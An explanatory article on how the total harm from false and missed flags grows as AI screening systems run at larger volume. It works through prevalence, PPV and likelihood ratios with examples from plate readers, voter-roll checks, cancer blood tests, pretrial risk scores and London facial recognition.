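# How error burdens change when AI multiplies the volume of consequential recommendations

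## What to count: flags, errors and prevalence

AI systems can examine people and cases far faster than any human staff, and many recommend actions such as taking a biopsy, stopping a car, suspending a payment or refusing a treatment. A *flag* is an output that marks a person or case for action. Some flags are wrong, and others are right but help nobody. The *error burden* of a system is the total harm from its wrong or useless recommendations, which depends on how many there are and how much harm each does. This burden can grow every year even if the system gets no worse at its task, because its owners run it on more cases. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades in population screening, which offers tests to large numbers of mostly healthy people. The vocabulary of screening applies with little change to policing, fraud detection and public benefits.

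### A plate reader at twenty times the volume

Automated licence-plate readers show the effect. A camera photographs each passing car, and software reads the plate and checks it against a "hot list" of plates that police want, such as those of stolen cars. A match sends an alert to officers. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes the current generation as combining high-speed cameras with artificial intelligence. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, was photographing more than a billion vehicles a month in March 2022, according to Stanley (2022), *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union. A company event page from mid-2025, *The Next Era of Policing Starts Now*, gave 10 billion reads a month. By July 2026 the company was advertising more than 20 billion, according to *Dozens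 of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, a legal group that represents residents suing two cities over their cameras.

Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass. If the same rate held in 2022, a billion reads a month would have produced 70 million failures, and 20 billion now produce 1.4 billion. Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reports that the company has also given a higher figure, about 99%. At that rate, the failures would number 10 million and 200 million. Failures grow twentyfold at either rate, even though the cameras are no less accurate than before.

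Very few misreads lead police to stop a driver, because the wrong string has to match a plate on the hot list and an officer has to act on the alert. But if the list and police habits stay the same, the number of these stops grows with the number of reads. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a camera misread one digit and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back of the car. The Institute for Justice searched media reports and court records and found at least 27 wrongful stops since 2018, most of them since 2023. Its running list has since grown to 37 entries, 32 of them from January 2023 or later. The institute thinks this is an undercount because nobody keeps a comprehensive database. Growing press attention may explain part of the rise.

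Machine misreads account for only about a third of the cases the institute analysed. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. Stanley argued in 2022 that volume matters for these errors too. When officers ran plates by hand, and only for cars that had caught their attention, mistakes in police databases did occasional damage. A stolen-car entry that stays in the database after the owner has recovered the car is harmless until the plate is read, and cameras now read nearly every plate that passes them.

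### The four outcomes and what to call them

Each case a system examines either has the target condition or does not, and the system either flags the case or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A *true positive* is a flagged case that has the condition, and a *false positive* is a flagged case that does not. A *false negative* is an unflagged case that has the condition, and a *true negative* is an unflagged case that does not.

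"Positive" here means only that the system raised a flag, but writers differ on which result they call positive. US employers use E-Verify, a government service that matches data without AI, to check whether new hires may legally work. Forum Together counts 52,280 cases in fiscal 2017 in which E-Verify failed to confirm a worker who then successfully contested the result. It calls these "false negatives" because it treats a confirmation as the positive result. Under the definition used here, they are false positives. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking which result each source counts as positive.

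Suppose a system examines 10,000 people, 1% of whom have a condition. It flags 90% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The four standard measures are all ratios of numbers in this table:

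- *Prevalence* is the share of examined cases that have the condition: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag: 9,801 of 9,900, or 99%. The remaining 1% is the false-positive rate.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct: 90 of 189, or 48%.

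Machine-learning papers often say "recall" for sensitivity, "precision" for PPV and "base rate" for prevalence. But in breast screening, a "recall" means that the programme calls a woman back for more tests.

The example system errs on 109 people in 10,000, so its overall accuracy is 98.9%. A system that never flagged anyone would score 99%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so when the condition is rare, it mostly reflects results for healthy people. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a related case for examining the whole "error profile", meaning the number or percentage of errors of each type, because false positives and false negatives can affect the quality of a decision very differently.

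PPV is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, true and false. With p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

PPV = (Se × p) / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

In the example this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 0.48. The same relation is easier to reason with as a ratio of true flags to false ones:

true flags : false flags = [p / (1 − p)] × [Se / (1 − Sp)]

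The first bracket describes the population. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which describes the system by how many times more likely it is to flag someone with the condition than someone without it. Here the likelihood ratio is 90 and the odds of having the condition are 1 to 99, so there are 90 true flags for every 99 false ones. For flags to be right more often than wrong, the likelihood ratio has to exceed (1 − p) / p. At 1% prevalence that threshold is 99, slightly above this system's 90.

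Most real systems have much lower likelihood ratios. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a ratio of 4.3 for violent offences for COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. In the Florida county that supplied the data, 17.3% of defendants went on to reoffend violently, under a broad definition of violence. At that prevalence, 47% of the tool's flags are correct. At a prevalence of 2%, which is at the low end of what is typical for serious violence before trial, the same ratio gives a projected 8%. A court that detained everyone flagged would then hold 12.5 people for each offence it prevented, compared with about two at the Florida prevalence.

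Even a very low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones when the condition is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) considers software that scans documents for the hidden statistical marks that some AI text generators leave. In its hypothetical example, 0.1% of a million documents are marked, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It produces about 900 true flags and 999 false ones, a PPV of 47.4%. The false-positive rate is a tenth of that in the 10,000-person example, but the condition is also a tenth as common, so the two differences almost exactly cancel out.

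### Why people overlook prevalence

Psychologists call the habit of giving too little weight to prevalence *base rate neglect*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard example of mammography. If 1% of women have breast cancer and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, only about 7% of those who test positive once have the disease. Many people, including physicians, guess far higher. Some physicians give the sensitivity as their answer, and others subtract one published figure from the other.

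The mistake is understandable. Sensitivity is the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive, but a doctor holding a positive result needs the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The two sound alike, and only the first is printed in the test's documentation. Percentages also hide how large the healthy group is. One remedy is to restate the problem in whole people, a format researchers call natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test detects 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 women without cancer, so 8 of the 107 positive results are correct. This format still requires some mental arithmetic, but it shows the 99 false positives directly.

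AI advice can reduce or worsen neglect of base rates. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people online judge whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI tool. One version of the tool was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. With the skewed version, participants became worse at telling when to rely on the advice, and the tool's bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The balanced version helped reduce this neglect. The study shows that the two biases can compound, but because it was small and used lay people and synthetic data, it is weak evidence of how strongly they would do so among professionals.

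Similarly, a plate reader that is right 93% or 99% of the time can still produce mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are so rare in traffic that even occasional misreads of ordinary cars can outnumber them. In Roseville, California, Flock sent police 1,427 alerts over two years for cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony. According to the Institute for Justice, the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them.

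### Error rate and error burden

If the system in the 10,000-person example examines 100,000 people with the same mix of cases, 1,000 of them have the condition and 99,000 do not. The system correctly flags 900 people with the condition, misses the other 100, and falsely flags 990 people without it. Every count is ten times higher, but sensitivity, specificity and PPV are unchanged. The *error rate*, the share of examined cases that the system gets wrong, is also still 1.09%. A performance report that gave only percentages would look the same at both volumes, although 891 more people would have received a false flag.

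The error burden can go into a formula as well. If N is the number of cases examined, and each false positive and each false negative does some average amount of harm, then:

error burden = N × [(1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × harm per false positive + p × (1 − Se) × harm per false negative]

A full account adds a third term for *overdiagnosis*, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. The terms inside the brackets are averages per case, and N multiplies them, so the burden grows in proportion to use as long as the averages stay constant. They may change, though, because a larger programme may reach different people, and overloaded staff may handle each false flag less well. The harm of a single false flag also ranges from a minute of a clerk's time to a month in jail, so two systems with the same number of false flags can impose very different burdens.

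E-Verify is a measured example at national scale. In fiscal 2017, it wrongly failed to confirm 52,280 cases, or 0.15% of some 34.9 million checks. Jenks gave roughly the same measure for the first half of fiscal 2025 in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, reporting that 0.19% of 21.3 million checks were confirmed only after an initial mismatch. That is about 40,000 people in six months, or some 81,000 a year at the same pace. The rate rose by 0.04 percentage points, while the annual count rose by more than half. Growth in volume and the higher rate contributed about equally to that increase.

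People asked to judge an error rate in the abstract may accept one whose consequences would surprise them. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) uses an experiment on how acceptable people find the mistakes of software that screens passenger records for suspected criminals. It derives a "justifiable" false-positive rate of 12.7% for air travel, which would require around 140,000 manual checks a day across the European Union.

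### Substitution and expansion

A count of errors is little help in judging whether a system does harm on balance unless one also knows what would have happened without it. In *substitution*, an organisation uses AI for decisions that people were already making, and the AI's errors replace human ones. In *expansion*, it uses AI for decisions that nobody made before, so every error is new, including every false flag.

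The 10,000-person example works for both. Suppose human examiners doing the same job have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, figures invented for the comparison.

| Who examines the 10,000 people | False flags | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | 297 | 15 |
| The AI system | 99 | 10 |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 |

If the AI replaces human examiners, there are 198 fewer false flags and 5 fewer missed cases, so the burden falls however one weights the two kinds of error. If the AI is used where no one was checking before, it wrongly flags 99 people and finds 90 of the 100 cases that would have gone unnoticed. Before counting the cost of running the system, this expansion does more good than harm if finding one case does more than 1.1 times as much good as one false flag does harm. Finding an early cancer easily meets that threshold, but finding a minor bookkeeping irregularity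 may well not if a flag freezes someone's bank account.

AI mammogram reading mostly substitutes for human reading where screening programmes already exist, as in the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported reading. Human reading already produces many false positives. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites American data in which 50 to 56% of women screened every year for ten years had at least one false-positive recall, depending on the type of X-ray. It puts the cost of false-positive mammograms in the United States at about $2.8 billion a year. The review also finds that AI-assisted reading can lower the recall rate while maintaining or improving cancer detection. An AI reader could therefore make thousands of mistakes a year and still be an improvement, which a count of its mistakes alone would not show.

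The Apple Watch's high blood pressure alert, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in September 2025, is closer to pure expansion. A machine-learning algorithm checks 30-day periods of readings from the watch's optical sensor for signs of hypertension. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives the alert's sensitivity as 41.2% and its specificity as 92.3%. Researchers at Utah, Pennsylvania and elsewhere applied these figures to a national health survey. According to the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?*, an alert means a 47% chance of hypertension for a wearer under 30 and an 81% chance for one aged 60 or over. The difference comes from prevalence, which is 14% in the younger group and 45% in the older.

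Those figures imply about 580 correct alerts and 660 false ones among 10,000 eligible wearers under 30. All 660 false alerts are new errors, in people whom guidelines would otherwise have sent for a blood pressure check only every three to five years. But the burden on each person is modest, since they are told to measure their blood pressure at home for a week and talk to a doctor. The correct alerts go to about 580 people with hypertension, which they could not feel and which is the leading modifiable cause of heart disease. The watch also misses about 820 of the younger wearers who have hypertension. Most of them would have gone undiagnosed without it too, so the harm it adds is false reassurance, as some may skip a proper cuff measurement because they received no alert.

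Expansion looks much worse when the condition is very rare and a flag takes something away at once. In the United States, SAVE, a federal service that checks citizenship and immigration records, now searches whole state voter rolls for noncitizens and people who have died. SAVE uses data matching rather than AI, but the arithmetic is the same. By May 2026 it had checked at least 67 million registrations and flagged tens of thousands of them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Some states give flagged voters a month to prove their eligibility, while others suspend the registration immediately. The Texas Tribune found at least 87 voters across 29 Texas counties who had been flagged in error. All three people flagged in Duval County were citizens. SAVE's accuracy in manual reviews fell from 99% to 98% in a year, according to The Washington Times (2026), which means the share of errors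 doubled. Since noncitizens seldom vote, the search has few cases to find, and so little benefit to weigh against the harm to eligible voters.

Plate readers substitute for typing when they check cars that officers would have checked anyway, and their other checks are expansion. In Los Angeles, nearly all the checks must be expansion, because police cameras there made 210,568,103 reads in August and September 2025. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) traced the outcomes of alerts inside patrol cars. In 161 cases, the plate matched the hot list but the car was not stolen, often because nobody had removed an old entry, as 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* explains. Another 337 alerts led police to a stolen car, and 68 led to arrests. The calculation should include both the 161 errors and the 337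 recoveries, after subtracting from the recoveries any cars that patrols would have found without the cameras.

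## Forecasting how the mix of cases changes as volume grows

When an organisation raises its volume, it usually moves on to people at lower risk, tests the same people again, asks more questions about each of them, or acts on weaker evidence, rather than examining more of the same kinds of case. Each of these changes affects prevalence, sensitivity or specificity, so the average harm per case measured at the old volume stops applying. The error-burden formula, which multiplies the number of cases by the average harm per case, therefore needs a new average for the new volume.

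### Examining people at lower risk

An organisation that pays for every examination usually starts with the people most likely to have the condition. When AI makes examinations cheap, the organisation can afford to examine everyone else too. Suppose the system that examined 10,000 people, 1% of whom had the condition, now also examines another 90,000, 0.1% of whom have it. Its sensitivity stays at 90% and its specificity at 99%.

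| | Original group | Added group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People examined | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| People with the condition | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| True flags | 90 | 81 | 171 |
| False flags | 99 | 899 | 998 |
| PPV | 48% | 8% | 15% |
| False flags per true flag | 1.1 | 11.1 | 5.8 |

The earlier tenfold expansion, which kept the same mix of cases, produced almost as many false flags (990) but 900 true ones. Nearly everyone is healthy in both scenarios, and false flags depend mainly on how many healthy people the system examines, while true flags depend on how many people have the condition.

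The pooled PPV of 15% describes neither group, and it can make a harmful expansion look worthwhile. Suppose finding one case does as much good as eight false flags do harm, and count the harm of one false flag as one unit. The original programme then has a net benefit of 90 × 8 − 99, or 621 units, while the added group has a net benefit of 81 × 8 − 899, a loss of 251. The combined programme still has a net benefit of 370, so it would pass an overall evaluation, even though stopping at the first 10,000 people would have done more good. Economists make the same distinction between average and marginal returns. A forecaster should therefore divide the population into bands by risk, estimate the flags in each, and judge whether each band is worth adding. Searching whole voter rolls for noncitizens, who seldom register, is a near-extreme case of this kind of expansion.

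The example also assumes that the system works equally well in both groups, which may not be true. Low-risk people who have the condition may have milder forms that are harder to detect, which would lower sensitivity. Low-risk people without the condition may also have fewer other illnesses that resemble it, which would raise specificity. Figures measured on the original group cannot show whether either effect occurs.

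### Repeating the test

Now suppose the system examines the original 10,000 people again a year later. The first round found 90 of the 100 cases, and those people have left for treatment. If another 20 people have developed the condition since, 30 of the remaining 9,910 have it, a prevalence of 0.3%. The second round gives 27 true flags and 99 false ones, so PPV drops from 48% to 21%. Screening specialists call the first examination the *prevalent round* because it picks up cases that have accumulated over years. Later examinations are called *incident rounds* and mostly pick up cases that have arisen since the previous one.

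This calculation still overstates the system's performance, because it assumes a 90% chance of catching the ten cases it missed in the first round. The software may classify some of them as normal every time. If it misses all ten again and finds 18 of the 20 new ones, its sensitivity in the second round is 60% and its PPV is 15%. Earlier rounds can thus lower PPV both by making the condition rarer and by removing the cases that are easiest to find.

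At a 1% false-positive rate, a healthy person's chance of at least one false flag rises to 9.6% after ten rounds if the errors are independent. If the same harmless feature triggers the system each time, it flags the same 1% of healthy people every round. The number of false flags is the same either way, but a programme that keeps records of resolved flags can avoid many of the repeats.

The NHS-Galleri trial tested repeated screening in England's National Health Service. Galleri is a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, which funded the trial. It examines chemical marks on DNA fragments in the blood, some of which come from tumours, and uses a machine-learning classifier to detect patterns that signal cancer. About 142,000 adults aged 50 to 77 gave blood in three yearly rounds. The researchers had samples from half the participants tested straight away and stored those from the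 other half, who served as a control group.

In *NHS-Galleri*, Swanton, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported on 197,146 tests, of which 1,801 were positive. Doctors confirmed cancer in 937 of the positive cases, and the other 864 were false positives. Another 2,114 cancers were found after a negative test. Specificity was 99.55% and sensitivity was 30.7%. Positive predictive value was 52% overall and 58% in the first round.

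The published figures suggest that only a small part of the fall in PPV came from the first round having made cancer rarer. Sensitivity also fell, from 37.2% in the first round to 30.7% over all three, and the ratio of true to false positives is proportional to sensitivity. That ratio fell by 21%, from 1.38 to 1.08, and the lower sensitivity would have reduced it by 17% even if prevalence had not changed.

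Swanton and colleagues' slides don't give prevalence or specificity by round, but these can be roughly estimated from the widths of the confidence intervals. The widths imply about 720 positives and 1,150 cancers in the first round. By this estimate, around 1.6% of people tested had cancer in the first round and 1.5% in the later ones, while PPV in the later rounds was about 48%. New cancers seem to have largely replaced those that the first round removed. One possible explanation for the fall in sensitivity is that the first round removed tumours that shed a lot of DNA and left those that shed little.

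The numbers of late-stage cancers (stages 3 and 4) are weak evidence of the same pattern. Among 12 cancer types chosen in advance, doctors diagnosed 250 late-stage cancers in the tested group in the first round, against 211 in the control group. The tested group then had fewer than the control group in the second round (179 against 189) and the third (214 against 243). We would expect this if the first round brings forward the diagnosis of cancers that have been growing for some time. But each of the three differences is small enough to be chance, and follow-up after the third round varied from 12 to 22 months.

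The test had a PPV above 50%, but the trial missed its primary endpoint, a reduction in late-stage cancers of those 12 types. There were 706 in the tested group and 688 in the control group. Stage 4 cancers alone were 14% less common with testing, but the confidence interval barely excluded no effect. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the main results in September 2026 and ran an editorial on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. The editorial's answer was "an unambiguous 'no,'" as quoted in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

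Anyone planning yearly tests needs figures from the later rounds, which are less widely circulated than others. GRAIL's *NHS-Galleri Trial FAQs* gives patients a PPV of around 62% from a different study. According to Targeted Oncology (2026), the company's application for US approval uses data from the English trial's first round and one year of follow-up from a US study.

### Asking more questions of each case

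Software can also run many checks on the same person. Suppose it runs 15, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and flags anyone who fails at least one. If the checks are independent, a person without the condition has an 86% chance of passing all of them (0.99 to the power of 15) and a 14% chance of being flagged. In the 10,000-person example, this would mean 1,385 false flags instead of 99. Even if the extra checks found every one of the 100 people with the condition, PPV would fall from 48% to 7%.

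Real checks are seldom independent. Someone who travels often may fail both a check on foreign spending and a check on absences from home. Correlation doesn't change the average number of failed checks, which stays at 0.15 per innocent person, but it changes how those failures are spread across people. If every innocent person who failed one check failed all 15, the system would flag only 1% of innocent people instead of 14%.

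The effect reverses when the system requires several failures before it raises a flag. With independent checks, 0.04% of innocent people would fail three or more of the 15, but with perfectly correlated checks the figure is again 1%, about 24 times as high. Designers often require several failures to guard against coincidence, and correlation weakens that protection.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why requiring many matches protects innocent people less than it seems to, even when the attributes are independent. If a system monitors 1,000 attributes and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, the chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000 would flag 0.0226% of innocent people, or about 226 in a city of a million.

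Pollanen then built a mock screening system from US census records on 30,162 people. It had 15 yes-or-no indicators, such as being self-employed, working more than 50 hours a week or being born abroad. The data contain no real suspects, so every flag counts as false. Pollanen compared the results with the Poisson distribution, a standard formula that assumes matches are independent.

| Matches required for a flag | Share of people flagged | Share the formula predicts |
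|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 0.31% | 0.4% |

At four to seven matches, the system flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the formula predicts. Pollanen attributes the excess to correlation. The comparison probably understates correlation's effect, because the Poisson formula is meant for rare matches and predicts too wide a spread of match counts when some indicators are common. At eight matches the excess disappears, perhaps because some indicators exclude each other, such as working part-time and working more than 50 hours a week.

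In real systems too, the share changes quickly with the number of matches required, and correlation can make a forecast based on independence too low. The percentages themselves do not carry over. Nearly half of the people in the data were married and nearly half were aged 35 to 55, and both traits counted as indicators. Pollanen also had no operational surveillance data to test.

Adding data has a similar effect to adding people, but it is easier to overlook because the rule for raising a flag stays the same. In one of Pollanen's examples, a border system checks travellers against 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least five. If an innocent traveller has a 1% chance of matching each indicator, the system would at first flag about 0.4% of innocent travellers. If the number of indicators grew by 50% a year, innocent travellers would average five matches each after four years,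 and the system would flag more than half of these travellers. A longer look-back period, such as the one in the UK Child Benefit data-matching scheme, also gives each person more chances to match.

These extra chances are not equally distributed. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, also by Pollanen, models two groups in which 3% of people would commit a violent offence. Among people who would not, police have recorded each of ten risk markers for 15% in one group and 35% in the other, which is more heavily policed. The same scoring rule has a PPV of 64% in the first group and 11% in the second. The gap depends on invented parameters, including the assumption that offenders have equally long records in both groups. But the mechanism is plausible wherever a system counts entries in official files, because people under closer official scrutiny have more entries.

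Checking for many conditions doesn't have to produce many false positives if a single decision covers all of them. Galleri screens for more than 50 types of cancer. Fifty independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag about 40% of healthy people. Galleri's classifier makes a single decision about whether there is a cancer signal, and its false-positive rate in the trial was 0.45%.

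### Lowering the threshold

An organisation can also get more flags from the same people and data by acting on lower scores, which raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Suppose a lower threshold raises the example system's sensitivity from 90% to 95% and cuts its specificity from 99% to 95%. The system now makes 95 true flags and 495 false ones among the 10,000 people, so PPV is 16%.

The average again does not show how few of the added flags are correct. The lower threshold added 5 true flags and 396 false ones, so only about 1% of the new flags are correct. If one found case offsets eight false flags, as assumed earlier, the 5 extra cases offset only 40 of the 396 extra false flags.

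In Pollanen's census data, lowering the requirement from eight matches to seven raised the number of people flagged from about 94 to about 510. At three matches the system flagged some 12,600 people, more than 130 times as many as at eight. A seemingly small change to a setting can therefore produce more flags than an organisation can handle if it planned its staffing around a pilot.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but may concentrate those that remain. Asian and Pacific Islander men, who had the most matches on average, made up 2% of the census sample. They received 5% of the flags at a threshold of five matches and 17% at eight. The 17% figure comes from only about 16 men, but their share had already risen to 9% at seven matches.

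### The "likelihood ratio wall"

American courts apply risk scores to more than a million defendants a year, and some judges use them to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Typically, only 2 to 5% of defendants are arrested for serious violence in that period. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, the scores are far too weak to predict these arrests. The likelihood ratio required for a flag to be right half the time rises steeply as prevalence falls, and current tools reach only about 2 to 6. The table shows the required ratio beside the positive predictive value (PPV) that the paper projects for COMPAS.

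| Prevalence of violent reoffending | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% | Projected PPV at a ratio of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (Florida data) | 4.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 32 | 12% |
| 2% | 49 | 8% |

The paper proves that recalibrating the scores, a common proposal, cannot help. Recalibration makes a stated risk of 10% correspond to 10% of people reoffending, but it keeps people in the same order. For any given number of flags, the same people are therefore flagged, and the likelihood ratio doesn't change.

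The arithmetic is sound and applies to a human judge as much as to software. The projections are less certain, because only the first row of the table is a measurement. Its likelihood ratio of 4.3 comes from 4,743 defendants in one county, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.8. At 3% prevalence, that interval alone gives a PPV of 9% to 15%. The other rows also assume that a ratio measured for a broad definition of violence holds for arrests for violent felonies, which the paper does not test. Still, the ratio would have to be more than seven times as high for flags at 3% prevalence to be right half the time. Other evidence makes that unlikely. A review of 19 risk tools found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect ranking. An AUC of that size usually corresponds to a likelihood ratio below 5.

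The prevalence estimate could also be too low, because researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom judges released, and judges try to detain the most dangerous. The paper describes its estimates as conservative for this reason, but correcting for it would weaken the paper's argument, since a higher prevalence makes the tools look better. If the true figure were 6% instead of 3%, the required ratio would fall from 32 to about 16 and the projected PPV would rise from 12% to 22%, so most of the people flagged would still be false positives.

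A court could also flag only people with the very highest scores, which would normally raise the likelihood ratio. But according to the paper, getting a PPV above 50% at 3% prevalence from the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted of the newer tools, would probably require a cut-off so strict that the tool would flag very few people and miss most of those who reoffend. "Wall" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because a high likelihood ratio is mathematically possible, although existing tools can reach one, if at all, only by flagging very few people.

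The 50% standard is likewise a choice. The paper borrows it by analogy from civil law, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. An organisation might accept a much lower PPV for a reminder to attend court than for a month in jail. With a projected PPV of 8 to 18%, though, most people whom a court detained because of such a flag would not have committed the offence, and no reasonable correction to the inputs would change that.

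### Better tests and better targeting

A sufficiently specific test can make positive results reliable at almost any prevalence. DNA matching is the standard example. Pollanen puts the probability that an innocent person's profile matches by coincidence at around one in a trillion. In a database of a million people, the expected number of coincidental matches is therefore one in a million, so a match is strong evidence even if the search began with no suspect. The strength of that evidence is limited by laboratory errors, since laboratories contaminate or mislabel samples much more often than once in a trillion.

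A machine-learning test with a high likelihood ratio can partly make up for a low rate of true cases. Galleri's ratio in the trial was about 69, some 16 times that of COMPAS. Since 1.5% of tests were on people with cancer, a ratio of about 64 was enough for a PPV above 50%. In 2023, an advisory panel to the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, agreed that such tests might require a specificity above 99% to maintain a high PPV, depending on how common cancer was among the people tested. Galleri traded sensitivity for specificity, missing 69% of the cancers. Its PPV would also be lower in people at lower risk, at about 17% if it performed equally well where 0.3% had cancer.

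A second test can help too, if people are flagged only when both tests flag them. In the group of 90,000 people at lower risk, the first test produced 81 true flags and 899 false ones. An independent second test of the same quality, given only to those 980 people, would leave 73 true flags and 9 false ones, a PPV of 89%. Independence matters because a second algorithm trained on similar data may repeat the first one's mistakes.

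Better targeting raises prevalence instead. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026) announced another trial of cancer blood tests, which began in England in November 2026. Unlike in NHS-Galleri, family doctors will use the tests to help decide which patients with abdominal symptoms need investigation for cancer. More than 20,000 patients aged 45 or over may take part, according to EconoTimes' *England Begins Five-Year Trial of Blood Tests to Guide Cancer Referrals* (2026). If 5% of such patients had cancer, a test with a likelihood ratio of 69 would have a PPV of 78%. The ratio could differ in people with symptoms, because their tumours may be easier to detect and their other illnesses may cause more false positives.

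Targeting can turn a harmful expansion into a useful one. If a short questionnaire picked out 9,000 of the 90,000 lower-risk people, and this group contained half of the 90 cases, its prevalence would be 0.5%. The system would make about 40 true flags and 90 false ones, a PPV of 31%. If one found case is again worth eight false flags, examining these 9,000 people would gain about 230 units, compared with a loss of 251 from examining all 90,000. The other 45 people with the condition, however, would not be tested.

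## Measuring the error rate and reading published figures

The forecasts so far assumed that a system's sensitivity and specificity were known. In practice, a forecaster has to measure them or find them in published figures, and a published "error rate" often describes something else. It may give wrong flags as a share of all cases examined, of cases without the condition, or of all flags. The choice of denominator can change the figure by a factor of a thousand or more.

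### Three rates from the same errors

Statisticians call the share of flags that are wrong the *false discovery rate*, which equals 1 minus PPV. The table gives all three rates for the example system (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) when it examines 10,000 people at two levels of prevalence.

| | 1% have the condition | 50% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 99 | 50 |
| As a share of cases examined | 0.99% | 0.5% |
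| As a share of innocent cases (the false-positive rate) | 1% | 1% |
| As a share of flags | 52% | 1.1% |

When the condition is rare, almost every case is innocent, so the first two rates are nearly equal and the third is far larger. When half the cases have the condition, all three are low. Someone who hears only that a system has "a 1% error rate" therefore can't tell whether its flags are nearly always right or usually wrong.

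Careful writers also confuse denominators. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, covered a study of SAVE, the federal service that searches voter rolls for noncitizens, and wrote that SAVE "misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens" in four jurisdictions. The one in five refers to flagged voters. It cannot refer to all voters, because SAVE flags only about one in 2,500 as a possible noncitizen. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026), published the same day, used the right denominator, reporting that 22% of flagged individuals were citizens.

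### Facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses live facial recognition. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares each one with a watchlist and alerts officers when the similarity score passes a threshold. From September 2024 to September 2025, the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force's announcement of its annual report, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is false alerts as a share of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is 0.48%, about 1,500 times as high.

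Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.0003% is the better guide to how likely the software is to mistake a passer-by for someone on the list. Once an officer has an alert, the chance that it is wrong is 0.48%. Even this higher figure implies a PPV of 99.5%, far above that of the medical and court tools discussed earlier.

The British Transport Police tried facial recognition at some of London's busiest stations. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that by June 2026 the police had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones.

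| | Metropolitan Police | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | over 330,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 0 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.48% | 100% |

The two operations made mistakes equally often per face scanned. The single false alert at the stations is too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate there could plausibly have been as high as one in 59,000 faces, but nothing suggests that the software's specificity was worse there. PPV was 99.5% on the streets and zero at the stations because the street cameras kept finding people on the watchlist and the station cameras found none. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of one false alert per 315,000 faces, most alerts are correct only if the cameras correctly identify more than one person per 315,000 faces. The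 street cameras correctly identified about 207 per 315,000.

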